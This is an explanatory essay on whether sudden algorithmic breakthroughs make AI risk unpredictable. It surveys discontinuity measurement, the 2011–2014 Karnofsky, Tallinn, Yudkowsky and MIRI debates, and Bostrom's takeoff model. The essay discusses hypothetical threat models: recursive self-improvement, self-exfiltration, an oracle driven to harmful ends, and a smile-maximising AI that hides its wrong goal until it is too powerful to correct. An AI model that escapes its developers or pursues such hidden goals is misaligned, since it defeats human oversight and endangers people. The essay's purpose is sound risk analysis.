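# Whether sudden algorithmic breakthroughs make AI risk unpredictable

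## What counts as an algorithmic breakthrough and as a jump in capability?

An algorithmic breakthrough in artificial intelligence (AI) is a new method that greatly improves what an AI system can do with given resources. Forecasters have long disagreed about how much such breakthroughs matter. Many forecasts extend a trend in which AI improves at a predictable rate as companies buy more and better chips, but a new method need not follow the trend in chips. Grace (2015) wrote in *The Biggest Technological Leaps* that some observers expect a massive jump because software seems open to groundbreaking insights and nobody has to build a factory to deploy an algorithm.

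The worry behind the dispute is about safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, lists among the risks of AI its use in cyberattacks and weapons development, and a "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way back. If AI could leap ahead without notice, nobody might have time to prepare for such things. The argument has four steps:

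1. Somebody finds one new insight into how to build intelligent systems.
2. The insight raises AI capabilities abruptly, far above the earlier trend.
3. Its developer gains great influence, because nobody else has anything comparable.
4. Everyone else has little warning.

Each step can fail while the others hold. Progress may depend on hundreds of small insights rather than a single missing one. A real insight may need years of engineering, or much larger computers, before it improves capability. Rivals may copy the method before its developer can do much with the lead. And a jump that comes while AI is still weak would itself give plenty of warning. All four steps together are also less likely than any one of them. If each step had a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones held (a figure for illustration only), the chance of all four holding would be about 24%. The further conclusion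 some people draw, that AI risk is impossible to forecast, needs a separate argument, because a forecaster can put a probability on an event whose date nobody knows.

### Hardware, data and algorithms

In an exchange with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn defined an algorithm as a sequence of instructions that transforms input into output (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). He described a program as implementing an algorithm using time, memory and energy. A program's results can therefore improve with either a bigger machine or a better algorithm, even if the other stays the same.

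Engineers build a present-day chatbot by writing a procedure that produces a model through learning, rather than by writing out instructions for answering questions. In deep learning, the technique behind today's general-purpose AI, data pass through layers of connected nodes. During training, the procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections, called "weights", when the model makes a mistake. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips; developers then refine the model for particular uses. Running the finished model is called inference. A breakthrough can come at any of these stages. The transformer, the network design behind most leading models, changed how models process text. Reasoning systems get more out of a model during inference by working through intermediate steps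 before they answer, though developers also have to train them to do this.

Compute is the amount of calculation that training or running a model takes. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) uses the rule of thumb that training a language model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (chiefly the weights) and D is the number of tokens (small pieces of text) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

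Hardware determines how many operations a developer can run, data determine what there is to learn, and the algorithm determines how much a model learns from each operation and each example. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) identifies growth in compute, data and algorithmic efficiency as the key drivers of frontier AI progress so far.

Researchers compare the results using benchmarks and scaling laws. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines benchmarks as standardised tests on a fixed set of tasks. *GATE* (2025), a paper that models the automation of work by AI, describes a scaling law as a simple function that relates a system's performance to a few large-scale properties, such as its number of parameters and training examples. The return on extra compute is therefore fairly predictable within one method, but a new method can follow a different scaling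 law.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If an old method needed 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a certain benchmark score and a new one needs 10²⁴, the new one is 50 times as efficient. One can also hold compute fixed and record how far capability rises, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses both measures. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. In an example from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), each year's innovations halve the compute needed for a fixed level of performance, so effective compute doubles every 12 months even if physical compute stays constant.

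The concept is a simplification, as *GATE* acknowledges. A single multiplier implies that a method saves the same share of compute in every training run, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the measured gain depends strongly on how much compute a run uses and on which older method serves as the reference. Some methods, called scale-dependent innovations, have an advantage that grows with the size of the run. Such a breakthrough can look minor in a small experiment and very large in a large one, so any estimate of its size needs to specify the scale.

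### Measuring a jump in years

Calling an advance a jump requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. The research group AI Impacts has developed the most explicit method for this. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would predict. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate of progress. Computer chess provides a modest example, since the best program's rating rose by slightly more than five years' worth of progress at once in 2007.

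AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a discontinuity in years of progress at the previous rate. In its hypothetical example, progress had been running at 2 units a year, the last record was 600 units five years ago, and a new device reaches 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress, and five years had already passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls jumps of at least ten years "substantial" and those of at least a hundred "large". It reserves "robust" for clear departures from an established trend, as opposed to a stray point in noisy data. Its historical survey, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), traced robust large jumps to only ten events.

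Gains in algorithmic efficiency multiply, so converting a sudden gain into years of normal progress requires logarithms. If efficiency normally grows by a factor *r* each year, a sudden gain by a factor *g* equals *n* years of progress, where *rⁿ* = *g*, or *n* = ln *g* / ln *r*. For example, if a new method made training 50 times as efficient overnight, the jump would equal about 3.6 years of progress on a trend of 3x a year (ln 50 / ln 3), or about 2.2 years on a trend of 6x a year (ln 50 / ln 6).

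It is uncertain which trend to use. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms double effective compute every 8.4 months, or about 2.7x a year, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months (about 6.3x to 1.8x a year). The same 50-fold gain equals a little over two years of progress at the fastest rate in that interval and nearly seven at the slowest.

The size of the jump also depends on the metric. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites growth of roughly 4x a year in the compute of the largest training runs. Together with a 3x yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, that makes effective compute grow 12x a year. The same 50-fold gain can therefore be correctly described as a jump of about 3.6 years in algorithmic efficiency or about 1.6 years in effective compute.

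None of these results comes near AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. If efficiency triples every year, a method would have to be about 59,000 times as efficient as its predecessor to reach it. A fast trend therefore makes it hard for any invention to count as a discontinuity. But a safety team that expected three and a half years to prepare and loses that time overnight is in trouble even if the jump falls below the threshold.

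Past data often fit more than one curve, and the estimated size of a jump can depend heavily on which curve is used. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. AI Impacts also fitted a hyperbola, which steepens faster than an exponential, and on that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

Comparisons between developers also need care. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. On a trend of 3x per year, a fivefold saving equals almost a year and a half of progress. But because the models come from different companies, the comparison does not show that anyone's methods improved that much within the month.

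### Steps, slopes and feedback

A step is a single jump, after which the old pace may resume. A change of slope is faster progress from some date onwards, with or without a step at the start. The record for the highest temperature at which a material superconducts shows both together: in 1987 one new compound brought 140 years of progress at once, and the pace then rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. Land speed records show a change of slope with hardly a step. The first jet-propelled car arrived just before the pace went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year, yet AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years when it measured all the records against linear progress. (Split into several shorter trends, the same records do contain a few, the largest of 25 years.)

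For AI, a sudden step and a change of slope differ mainly in how much warning they give. A 50-fold step puts its owner 50 times ahead of the old trend on the first day. If a new way of working instead raised the yearly gain from 3x to 6x, the same lead would take more than five and a half years to build up, and people who tracked the figures could see it growing. After that, the lead would keep growing beyond what the step gave.

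Progress can also be very fast without a sudden jump. Writers on the subject call the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level "takeoff". A takeoff might last eighteen months, with each month's systems only somewhat better than the previous month's. People could then study weaker systems before stronger ones arrived, but they might not have enough time to use what they learned.

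Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better successors that then do the same, could cause such speed. AI Impacts points out that this could look much like a discontinuity from outside if the growth rate rose far enough and soon enough, though it would not strictly be one, since each step is only a little faster than the one before. Suppose that each generation of AI improves on its predecessor by the same amount but takes half as long to develop: twelve months, then six, then three. Any number of generations would then fit into two years, even though no single one is a leap.

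The phrase "hard takeoff" often covers both a breakthrough and this feedback. A wiki article, *Sudden emergence*, separates them using a term it credits to the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Sudden emergence is a jump from AI systems of little consequence to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do about the full range of human intellectual work. The "explosive aftermath" is what may follow once AGI exists. The four-step argument mostly concerns sudden emergence. The argument does not depend on self-improving AI, although a breakthrough might also set off a feedback loop.

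### Efficiency, scores and effects on the world

A method can become much more efficient without improving the best available AI. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a case in which this fine-tuning reportedly cost about $10,000, likely orders of magnitude less than for larger models of similar ability. But distillation needs an existing teacher. It spreads capabilities to more developers and does not directly advance the frontier.

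Test scores can rise without much effect outside the test. Some models' training data included benchmark questions, and many benchmarks cover a narrow set of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between performance in testing and performance in real use. A sudden rise in a score is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change in what people can do with the system.

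A sudden advance in a technology may not have equally sudden effects on the world. Nuclear weapons raised the energy released per weight of explosive by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. AI Impacts found no clear progress in their cost-effectiveness, though it calls the evidence weak. Gradual progress can also have sudden effects, according to the essay *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*. Engines and chess programs improved gradually, but the ability to replace a horse or beat the best human player appeared suddenly. The essay applies this to dangerous AI capabilities such as virus design and self-exfiltration, in which an AI system copies itself out of its developer's hands. If AI gains several of these capabilities one after another, the last could make the combination dangerous with very little warning.

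AI Impacts is sceptical of such thresholds. Human skill varies widely, and machines overtake people at different times in different tasks, so even "competing with humans" is not a single threshold. This argument works well for the economy as a whole, where thousands of tasks average out. It is weaker for a particular danger, which may depend on whether a system has all of a few specific abilities. Forecasters could fail to warn of such a danger even without a breakthrough, because the technical trend would hold but they would not know where on it the threshold lay.

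## How was the question framed in the early 2010s?

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one insight could make AI suddenly powerful. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the non-profit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued that a few deep insights into how intelligence works could let a single project build an AI that improves itself. He thought this AI might go from modest to vastly superhuman ability within weeks or hours, an event he called "foom". Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, answered that innovation comes mostly from many small contributions spread over a whole economy. He expected each AI project to depend on tools and knowledge from others, so none of them could leave the rest far behind.

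Hanson expected growth to speed up. Yudkowsky later described Hanson's research on economic history in Open Philanthropy's *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014). By his description, the great economic changes of the past shortened the time the economy took to double, without a sudden jump in output. On a logarithmic chart, the record therefore looks like a chain of straight lines, each steeper than the last. Hanson also tried to extrapolate when the next change was due, but neither Yudkowsky nor Karnofsky found this convincing. Karnofsky guessed that the extrapolation rested on about three data points, and Yudkowsky thought it was more like five.

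Both debaters could imagine a very fast transition, but they disagreed about whether it would happen inside one organisation. For it to happen there, the main thing missing from AI would have to be a theory of intelligence, a small team would have to be able to find it, and the team's computers would have to be powerful enough to run the result. People who followed the subject disputed all of this over the next six years and left an unusually frank record of their arguments.

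### A predictor that works overnight

In 2011 Karnofsky was evaluating the Singularity Institute for GiveWell. He discussed it with Tallinn, who thought well of the Institute, in a phone call on 10 May and then by email until late June. Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who later became head of the AI company Anthropic, joined the call.

Tallinn told Karnofsky that he put the probability of people dying in an AGI disaster in double digits. He later gave at least a 10% chance that somebody would create AGI within two decades, which Karnofsky did not find unreasonable. Karnofsky's doubts were about the Institute's research, which he thought would matter only if there were a "hard takeoff", meaning that a super-intelligent machine appears overnight, and if that takeoff consisted of a computer rewriting its own source code.

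In an email two days after the call, Karnofsky argued that AI could become powerful suddenly without the rewriting. Once people had worked out how to make a computer do arithmetic, he wrote, computers surpassed humans at it practically overnight, just by following known procedures faster and more reliably. If researchers came to understand well enough how to turn data into predictions, they could program a computer to do it, and it would at once predict far better than people do. The computer would need no authority to act. It would take in data and report the likely consequences of different courses of action, which is why writers on the subject call such a system an "oracle".

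This is one of the purest cases of an algorithmic breakthrough anyone has proposed, since the whole jump comes from running a new method on existing machines. The comparison with arithmetic makes such a jump seem somewhat more plausible than it should. Even in arithmetic, weaker machines came first, as offices had used mechanical calculators for decades before electronic computers.

Tallinn replied that he had never considered this scenario. After a day's thought he told Karnofsky and Tallinn's eventual readers that there were three possibilities:

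1. The oracle cannot predict what changes to its own code and hardware would do. In that case it is not really more powerful than its creators, and Tallinn would not call its arrival a takeoff.
2. The oracle can predict those effects better than its developers can, and it goes on to make the changes. This is the classic runaway self-improvement.
3. The oracle could improve itself but refrains, either because some mechanism restrains it or (as Tallinn added two days later) because it has no drive to do so.

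Tallinn considered the restrained oracle unstable because anyone could connect it to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the action that best serves some measurable goal and then carries out that action. His example was a program that queries the oracle for which data packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. He also thought runaway self-improvement was more likely, because developers could more easily build a superintelligent program with help from its own early versions.

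Karnofsky did not see why an oracle would need restraining. He wrote a two-line program that calculates a prediction and prints it, and compared the system to Google Maps, which proposes a route but does not drive the car. He agreed that an oracle would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world than about the program acting on its own. An unscrupulous owner would immediately ask it for superweapons, and Karnofsky thought that a lead of a week, perhaps even a day, could be decisive. Research on giving AI good goals would not help, because such an owner would not use it.

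### Where the two of them parted

Karnofsky's scenario left out self-improvement, which he doubted would come first. A program can teach itself chess by trial and error because programmers can simulate the whole game. He thought a program would need a perfect simulation of the world to learn general intelligence the same way. He added that the great majority of superhuman programs owed their success more to people finding the right algorithm than to the programs teaching themselves from the rules alone.

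That was a fair description of chess programs in 2011, but it stopped being true in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules by playing against itself and beat the best conventional program. Language models then acquired broad abilities from human-written text, without any simulation of the world. Karnofsky had expected that researchers would have to understand and formalise general intelligence before they could build it, but developers built very capable systems without doing so.

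Karnofsky and Tallinn also disagreed about whether an AI that matched the human method of prediction could easily improve on it. Karnofsky doubted it, because evolution had tested the human method on the real world for millions of years and a computer could not do the same. Tallinn answered that human reasoning is recent in evolutionary terms and probably far from optimal, since evolution had to build it from unsuitable materials and selected for the survival of genes rather than for good thinking. He added that a mind with different abilities would find improvements that humans had missed. Karnofsky accepted some of this. By the end he thought there was a substantial probability that an AGI could improve its own algorithm, and also a substantial probability that it could not do so efficiently.

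Tallinn was more worried about a hard takeoff than Karnofsky, but he expected people to build AGI more gradually. He thought it unlikely that anybody would design an algorithm, type it in and press a key to run it. He expected a long process of revision, as in any complex software project, with developers using early versions of the system as extra programmers. Sudden progress would come late in that process, once the system contributed enough to its own development. In Karnofsky's picture, it would come when people first understood the algorithm, so observers might see nothing before then, whereas they could hope to see Tallinn's system while it was unfinished.

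Karnofsky, however, did not think his own sudden scenario was very likely. He believed people would create many revolutionary narrow AI systems before AGI, and teams of people and these systems would probably make the Institute's work obsolete. He gave the overnight oracle most of the probability he assigned to AGI scenarios, but he thought those scenarios together were fairly unlikely compared with the alternatives.

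Towards the end, Tallinn asked whether Karnofsky was at least 99% confident that the first AGI would be an oracle, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn put the probability of all three below 10% because the prediction contained too many "ands", and probably below 1% once he weighed other evidence. Karnofsky replied that this was not exactly his position. He added that one can rephrase any prediction as a product of indefinitely many conditions, and that he saw the Institute's scenario as the one that depended on a long chain of them.

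Both were right in their criticism of each other. Multiplying probabilities along a chain of steps is sound, but it makes any scenario that nobody has broken into steps look more likely by comparison. The claim that people will have plenty of warning should therefore be broken into steps too, as the four-step argument about breakthroughs was.

Amodei raised a different objection on the call. Tallinn had compared work on AI safety to defusing a bomb, and Amodei thought this assumed far too much. There might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what people imagined, and the actions they thought would defuse it might be the ones most likely to set it off. The Institute's ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI seemed to him so vague that they might not apply to what happened. He suggested that within a few years Google, Facebook or a similar organization could produce insights that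 changed everyone's opinion of what intelligent systems are like.

Tallinn doubted that such companies, except possibly Google, would do this, and looked instead to neuroscientists and AGI start-ups. He was right to make an exception for Google, whose researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. Amodei's remark also raises a problem for anyone forecasting breakthroughs, who may be watching for the wrong thing if a breakthrough changes which events are worth describing.

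### How much could anyone foresee?

Karnofsky published his case against the Institute in May 2012, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. The Google Maps comparison had by then become a general distinction between "tool" AI, which informs its user, and "agent" AI, which acts. He argued that the Institute had neglected tools, and that its disaster scenario depended on far more assumptions all being true than it appeared to. People might spend years using and testing tools before anybody built a powerful agent, which could give them warning. But his overnight predictor was also a tool, so building tools first gives people time only if the tools improve gradually.

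Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, and Anna Salamon argued the other side in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They argued that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow through self-improvement, but they gave no precise date. They listed developments that could slow AI down or speed it up. Better algorithms could speed it up, since a mathematical insight can cut the computation a task needs by orders of magnitude. They thought the possibility of a breakthrough was a reason to spread one's estimate over many decades, but that the estimate was still worth making.

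In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala assessed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Over a third of the predictions put it 16 to 25 years after they were made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like older predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished projects that need steady work from projects that need an insight. People can estimate how long a building will take because many have been built before, but they have much less to go on when they estimate when somebody will prove a famous conjecture. If AGI depends on a missing idea, its arrival is hard to predict for the same reason.

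This record counts against confident dates of any kind, including confidently distant ones. It does not show that breakthroughs are likely.

Karnofsky expressed similar doubts when he met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser in January 2014. He drew the future on a whiteboard as a staircase, with plateaus and sudden rises, and said that one of the steps would probably be AGI. But he could not say what the steps were, and he thought people had a very bad record of visualising where things were heading. He therefore argued that philanthropists should look into a list of possible disruptions and also do things that were plainly good. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky agreed with much of this but believed they could tell which items on the list mattered most. Muehlhauser suggested that they differed about what one can work out about the future, and Karnofsky called this their main disagreement.

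None of them thought that ignorance settled the question of how likely a breakthrough was. In the Open Philanthropy transcript, Karnofsky called it absurd that people who had no idea whether an event would happen concluded that they must give it at least a one in a thousand chance. Yudkowsky said he had tried to explain to people what was wrong with this reasoning. Not knowing how likely a breakthrough is doesn't set a minimum or maximum for its probability.

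### Would there be a warning?

In January 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). That October Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Karnofsky, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, to argue about MIRI's plans. Much of the argument in the edited transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), is about whether people would learn from weaker AI systems how to handle stronger ones.

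Yudkowsky said he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of AI disasters, each somewhat bigger than the last, that people could plot on neat charts. Instead, he expected the problems that worried him to appear only after an AI had improved itself far beyond its earlier level, when its circumstances would differ from those of every test. He gave the example of an AI that aims to produce smiles and at first can do so only by making people happy. It behaves well 10,000 times, then becomes powerful enough to manufacture smiling faces directly and covers the world with them. Its goal never changed, but the programmers had misunderstood it and could not have discovered their mistake from the 10,000 earlier observations.

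Steinhardt and Amodei found this kind of failure implausible. Steinhardt said that the world changes all the time, so an AI that could not cope with changed circumstances would break down long before it became superintelligent. Amodei suggested that many potentially dangerous systems would misunderstand the world and fail before they could do harm. To some extent, then, a system that worked would also be safe.

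Yudkowsky replied by distinguishing beliefs from values. An AI that believes objects fall upwards can notice its mistake when its predictions fail, but having the wrong values doesn't make any prediction fail. The AI can understand the world perfectly well and still pursue something nobody wanted. This is a good answer to Amodei, because it explains how competence could increase without safety. It is a weaker answer to Steinhardt, since developers may see a less powerful system pursue the wrong goal even when the system itself detects no error. Yudkowsky's argument works only if the bad behaviour stays hidden or out of the system's reach until the system is too powerful to correct.

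Karnofsky thought the discussion started in the wrong place, because people would have many opportunities to test and learn before anyone had to give a powerful AI a goal and switch it on. He thought these problems were best studied by experimenting on an actual AI, and in 2013 researchers had only theory. MIRI (2014) summarised Yudkowsky's reply that development might be faster and harder to control than people would like, so there might be no time left to use better tools when they arrived. This dispute about suddenness affected what safety researchers should do. Much of their work could wait for capable but manageable systems if those would arrive ten years before dangerous ones, but not if they would arrive only a month before.

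Warnings also help only if people act on them. Yudkowsky brought up a theory that at some "watershed moment" people would agree that AI was imminent and start taking it seriously, and Amodei said that he had offered this theory himself. Amodei and Karnofsky thought it relatively easy to rally people behind safety, and Amodei mentioned that NASA takes asteroids seriously even though the risk is tiny. Yudkowsky expected politicians to find AI much harder to understand than asteroids.

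Yudkowsky developed the point in January 2014. As far as he could tell, societies do not invest in preventing a kind of disaster until a large one has happened, and the research then takes years. He argued that the faster a technology advances, the worse the first major incident will be and the less time people will have before the next. Karnofsky had argued that faster progress in general might be safer, because inventions that reduce danger attract more effort and dangerous people would have less time to succeed by luck. He said he would think about Yudkowsky's objection. Neither argument depends on a single breakthrough, and Yudkowsky applied his to biotechnology as well as to AI.

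In the same conversation, Yudkowsky distinguished what the public sees from what happens in the laboratory. New products usually reach people through markets. A few people buy them while they are expensive, then the price falls, so everybody has a chance to see them coming. An AI or an engineered virus might affect the world without going through these stages. Yudkowsky allowed that the curve of economic growth might remain mathematically smooth, and said he had never cared much about its shape. The general population might still experience the change as effectively sudden.

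### A small team, cheap hardware and a missing theory

The participants disagreed about whether AGI depended on finding a theory. At least once, Yudkowsky leaned towards the idea of a hidden common principle. When Amodei asked him to imagine that Google had built a visual system as good as the human one, Yudkowsky asked whether it worked the way the brain does. He thought it very plausible that most of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, does more or less the same thing. If so, an engineer who copied the brain's method for vision might find that it worked for many other tasks. Amodei replied that nobody would know how close they had come to the human method until they tried their system on other tasks.

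Muehlhauser thought the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably a massive "kluge", a clumsy combination of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms. A kluge can be dangerous, and he expected it to be harder to make safe than a system designed with safety in mind. But it is unlikely to come from one deep insight. Because it would have so many parts, outsiders would have more partial versions to observe, although the last part could still make a large difference.

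Even people close to the subject found it hard to identify the important algorithm, as one exchange shows. Yudkowsky said of neural networks, the family of methods that includes today's leading models, "They're still there but they lost, right?" Steinhardt corrected him, saying they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky had meant the older networks, and thought the newer "deep belief networks" were something much better understood. Steinhardt said they were the same thing under new branding. The winning method was already public in October 2013, and a graduate student in the field knew it, so a breakthrough can surprise an informed outsider without being a secret.

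The idea that a small team could build AGI faced more criticism. In 2011 Karnofsky had called the oracle the most likely version of a "basement AI". By 2013 he was telling Yudkowsky that building a safe AI was too hard for a group Yudkowsky had assembled himself, and needed a broad, decentralised community of brilliant academics. Muehlhauser admitted that people reasonably asked how a non-profit team could build a safe AGI before the rest of the world built an unsafe one. This dispute was about safety research, but it is hard to believe both that a handful of people could solve AGI and that the much larger field would beat them to it.

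Yudkowsky could not see how open research would end well either. He could not picture a world where everyone knew how to build a safe AGI but nobody had known how to build any AGI five years earlier. MIRI's staff worried that published safety work would show others how to build AGI. That worry makes most sense if the main thing everyone lacks is a few ideas. If progress also needs money, equipment and years of engineering, publishing an idea helps others less.

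Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that creating a superintelligent AI would take significant infrastructure and expertise even once people understood the design principles, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). He therefore expected advanced AI to be much easier to police than engineered organisms, since nearly anyone can splice genes into bacteria in a rudimentary laboratory. This contradicts the idea that someone could build such an AI in a basement. A breakthrough could still be dangerous, because a large company has the infrastructure. Russell noted that a marginal improvement in an algorithm could already earn a company or an individual researcher billions of dollars, and he expected a race to improve and deploy the technology once it existed, with regulation struggling to keep up.

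Yudkowsky and Karnofsky both relied on powerful hardware in their arguments. Karnofsky's predictor surpassed people because it ran the human method on better machines. Yudkowsky said in 2013 that he was basically comfortable with the learning algorithms of the day at their current power, but would be much more worried if somebody ran them on a computer the size of the moon. He thus conceded that more computing power could make a familiar method dangerous without any new insight. In that case, people who watched the growth of computers would have some warning. A separate question is what happens when the computers already exist and only the method is missing, a situation writers call a hardware overhang.

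Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, did not rule out runaway improvement but saw no evidence that it was likely. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), he cited memory as an obstacle. Most systems that learned from experience could not run indefinitely, and CALO, an assistant funded by the American military research agency DARPA, filled its disks after about a week. This was good evidence about systems of the 2000s but weak evidence about later ones, since money and engineering can remove storage limits.

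Dietterich was just as doubtful about his own profession's foresight. He said computer scientists had developed the internet's protocols by the 1980s but still did not anticipate its huge expansion in the 1990s, or that the public would use computers mainly to communicate. They failed to foresee what people would do with a technology that was already public and years old, so better forecasts of algorithms would not have prevented the surprise.

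### From a story to an equation

Yudkowsky tried to make the old debate more precise in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked what return an AI would get if it reinvested its intelligence in becoming more intelligent, through more computing power or better algorithms. Growth would accelerate if each improvement made the next one easier to find, or at least not much harder, and would fade if the easy discoveries ran out quickly. He thought human evolution and other evidence pointed to strong returns, but acknowledged that the question needed much more research. That year, MIRI also published Grace's data on past progress in algorithms.

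Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the question its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He sorted takeoffs by their length. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. His analysis uses one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of well-directed effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. If the AI does nearly all the work on itself, and its effort is proportional to its intelligence, *I*, then *I* grows exponentially when recalcitrance is constant. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, intelligence grows by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance falls as *I* rises, growth is faster than exponential. The equation doesn't determine which case is real,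 so a person who predicts an explosion has to defend a claim about recalcitrance as well as one about AI doing research.

Bostrom judged a slow takeoff improbable. He thought that optimisation power would increase as an AI became more capable, because the AI would attract investment and contribute to its own improvement. He also saw several ways in which recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the AI, might be low at the critical time. For example, if programmers lack one key idea for a long time but have everything else they need by the time somebody finds it, the AI may then jump from below human level to far above it.

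This claim is more careful than the one Yudkowsky had defended in 2008 because it is conditional. It requires that the other components be ready and that the last one could not have arrived in weaker forms. The idea does not have to be a complete theory of intelligence or come from a small team.

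## How could one insight produce a sudden jump?

Bostrom's argument holds only if everything except the key idea is ready. That could mean the other components of the system, the computers to run it on, or both. People who expect a jump disagree about which matters more, so an objection that refutes one of their arguments may not refute another.

### The last part of the machine

An AI that lacks only the key idea Bostrom describes might become much more capable as soon as someone supplies it. Similarly, a steam locomotive without its pistons goes only as fast as people can push it, but it can pull a train once a mechanic fits them.

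One improvement could sharply increase how often an AI finishes long projects. Suppose a project has 100 steps, and failing any step ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about one project in 38,000 (0.9¹⁰⁰). A method that let it catch and fix nine out of ten of its mistakes would raise its accuracy to 99% per step, and it would then finish 37% of projects, even if nothing else about it changed. At 99.9% accuracy, it would finish about 90%.

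Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubts that AI will work this way. His essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) argued that people will have a slightly worse AI before they have an incredibly intelligent one, and that the slightly worse one will already transform the world. In a later exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky agreed that there will be precursors but denied that a precursor with 19 of the 20 critical insights must have 95% of the ability. He gave the example of the Wright brothers, who built prototypes before their Flyer, none of which flew 80% slower. He also argued that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added rather little to earlier AI technology and still broke the trend in Go.

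Yudkowsky's most useful example is the nuclear pile, where each neutron gives rise on average to *k* neutrons in the next generation. If *k* is 0.999, one neutron starts a chain that produces about 1,000 neutrons in total before dying out. A design change that raises *k* by 0.2%, to 1.001, makes the chain grow about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations, and it keeps growing until something stops it.

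People can use the same formula to see the threshold coming. Below it, the total is 1/(1 − *k*), or 10 neutrons at *k* = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago counted neutrons as they stacked their pile in 1942, and could predict roughly which layer would make it critical. A bystander waiting for useful power would have noticed nothing. The example supports the idea that effects can be sudden, but it is weak evidence that they are unpredictable, at least when people have a good theory and measure the right quantity. Nobody has a theory of intelligence they could use to work out how close they are to a threshold.

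A more practical objection is that people can stand in for the missing part. AI Impacts points out that drivers could benefit from computer navigation before cars could drive themselves. In the 100-step project, a person who checks every step can make the 90% system worth using straight away, so its makers can sell it and everyone else can see what it does. The breakthrough that makes the checker unnecessary would mainly change the speed and cost of the work. That could still be an enormous change, because some abilities don't combine well. For example, AI Impacts concedes that a human driver can't use a computer's fast reactions.

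The missing part may be a dataset rather than an algorithm. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how Fei-Fei Li's team assembled ImageNet, a collection of 14 million images labelled with nearly 22,000 categories. People doubted that the algorithms of the day would benefit from so many images, and in 2007 a mentor told Li she had taken the idea too far. In 2012 a neural network trained on ImageNet data beat its rivals by a wide margin, using methods whose basic principles were decades old. A forecaster who watched only for new algorithms would have missed the dataset's importance.

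### A simple core of intelligence

A single missing insight might also make up most of what advanced AI requires. In the version of this argument that AI Impacts describes, if a technology is simple, people may find it in a few steps, perhaps one, and if it is also valuable, each step will be large. Most of the evidence that intelligence is simple in this sense comes from biology.

The human genome has about three billion letters, which fit in less than a gigabyte, and it specifies the rest of the body as well as the brain. Chimpanzees have nearly the same genome, so a fairly small number of genetic changes must account for whatever separates the two species at birth. Yudkowsky argues that natural selection improved a brain for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and that brain turned out to be general enough for metallurgy and nuclear physics. Some modest changes to a chimp-like mind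 must therefore add a great many abilities at once.

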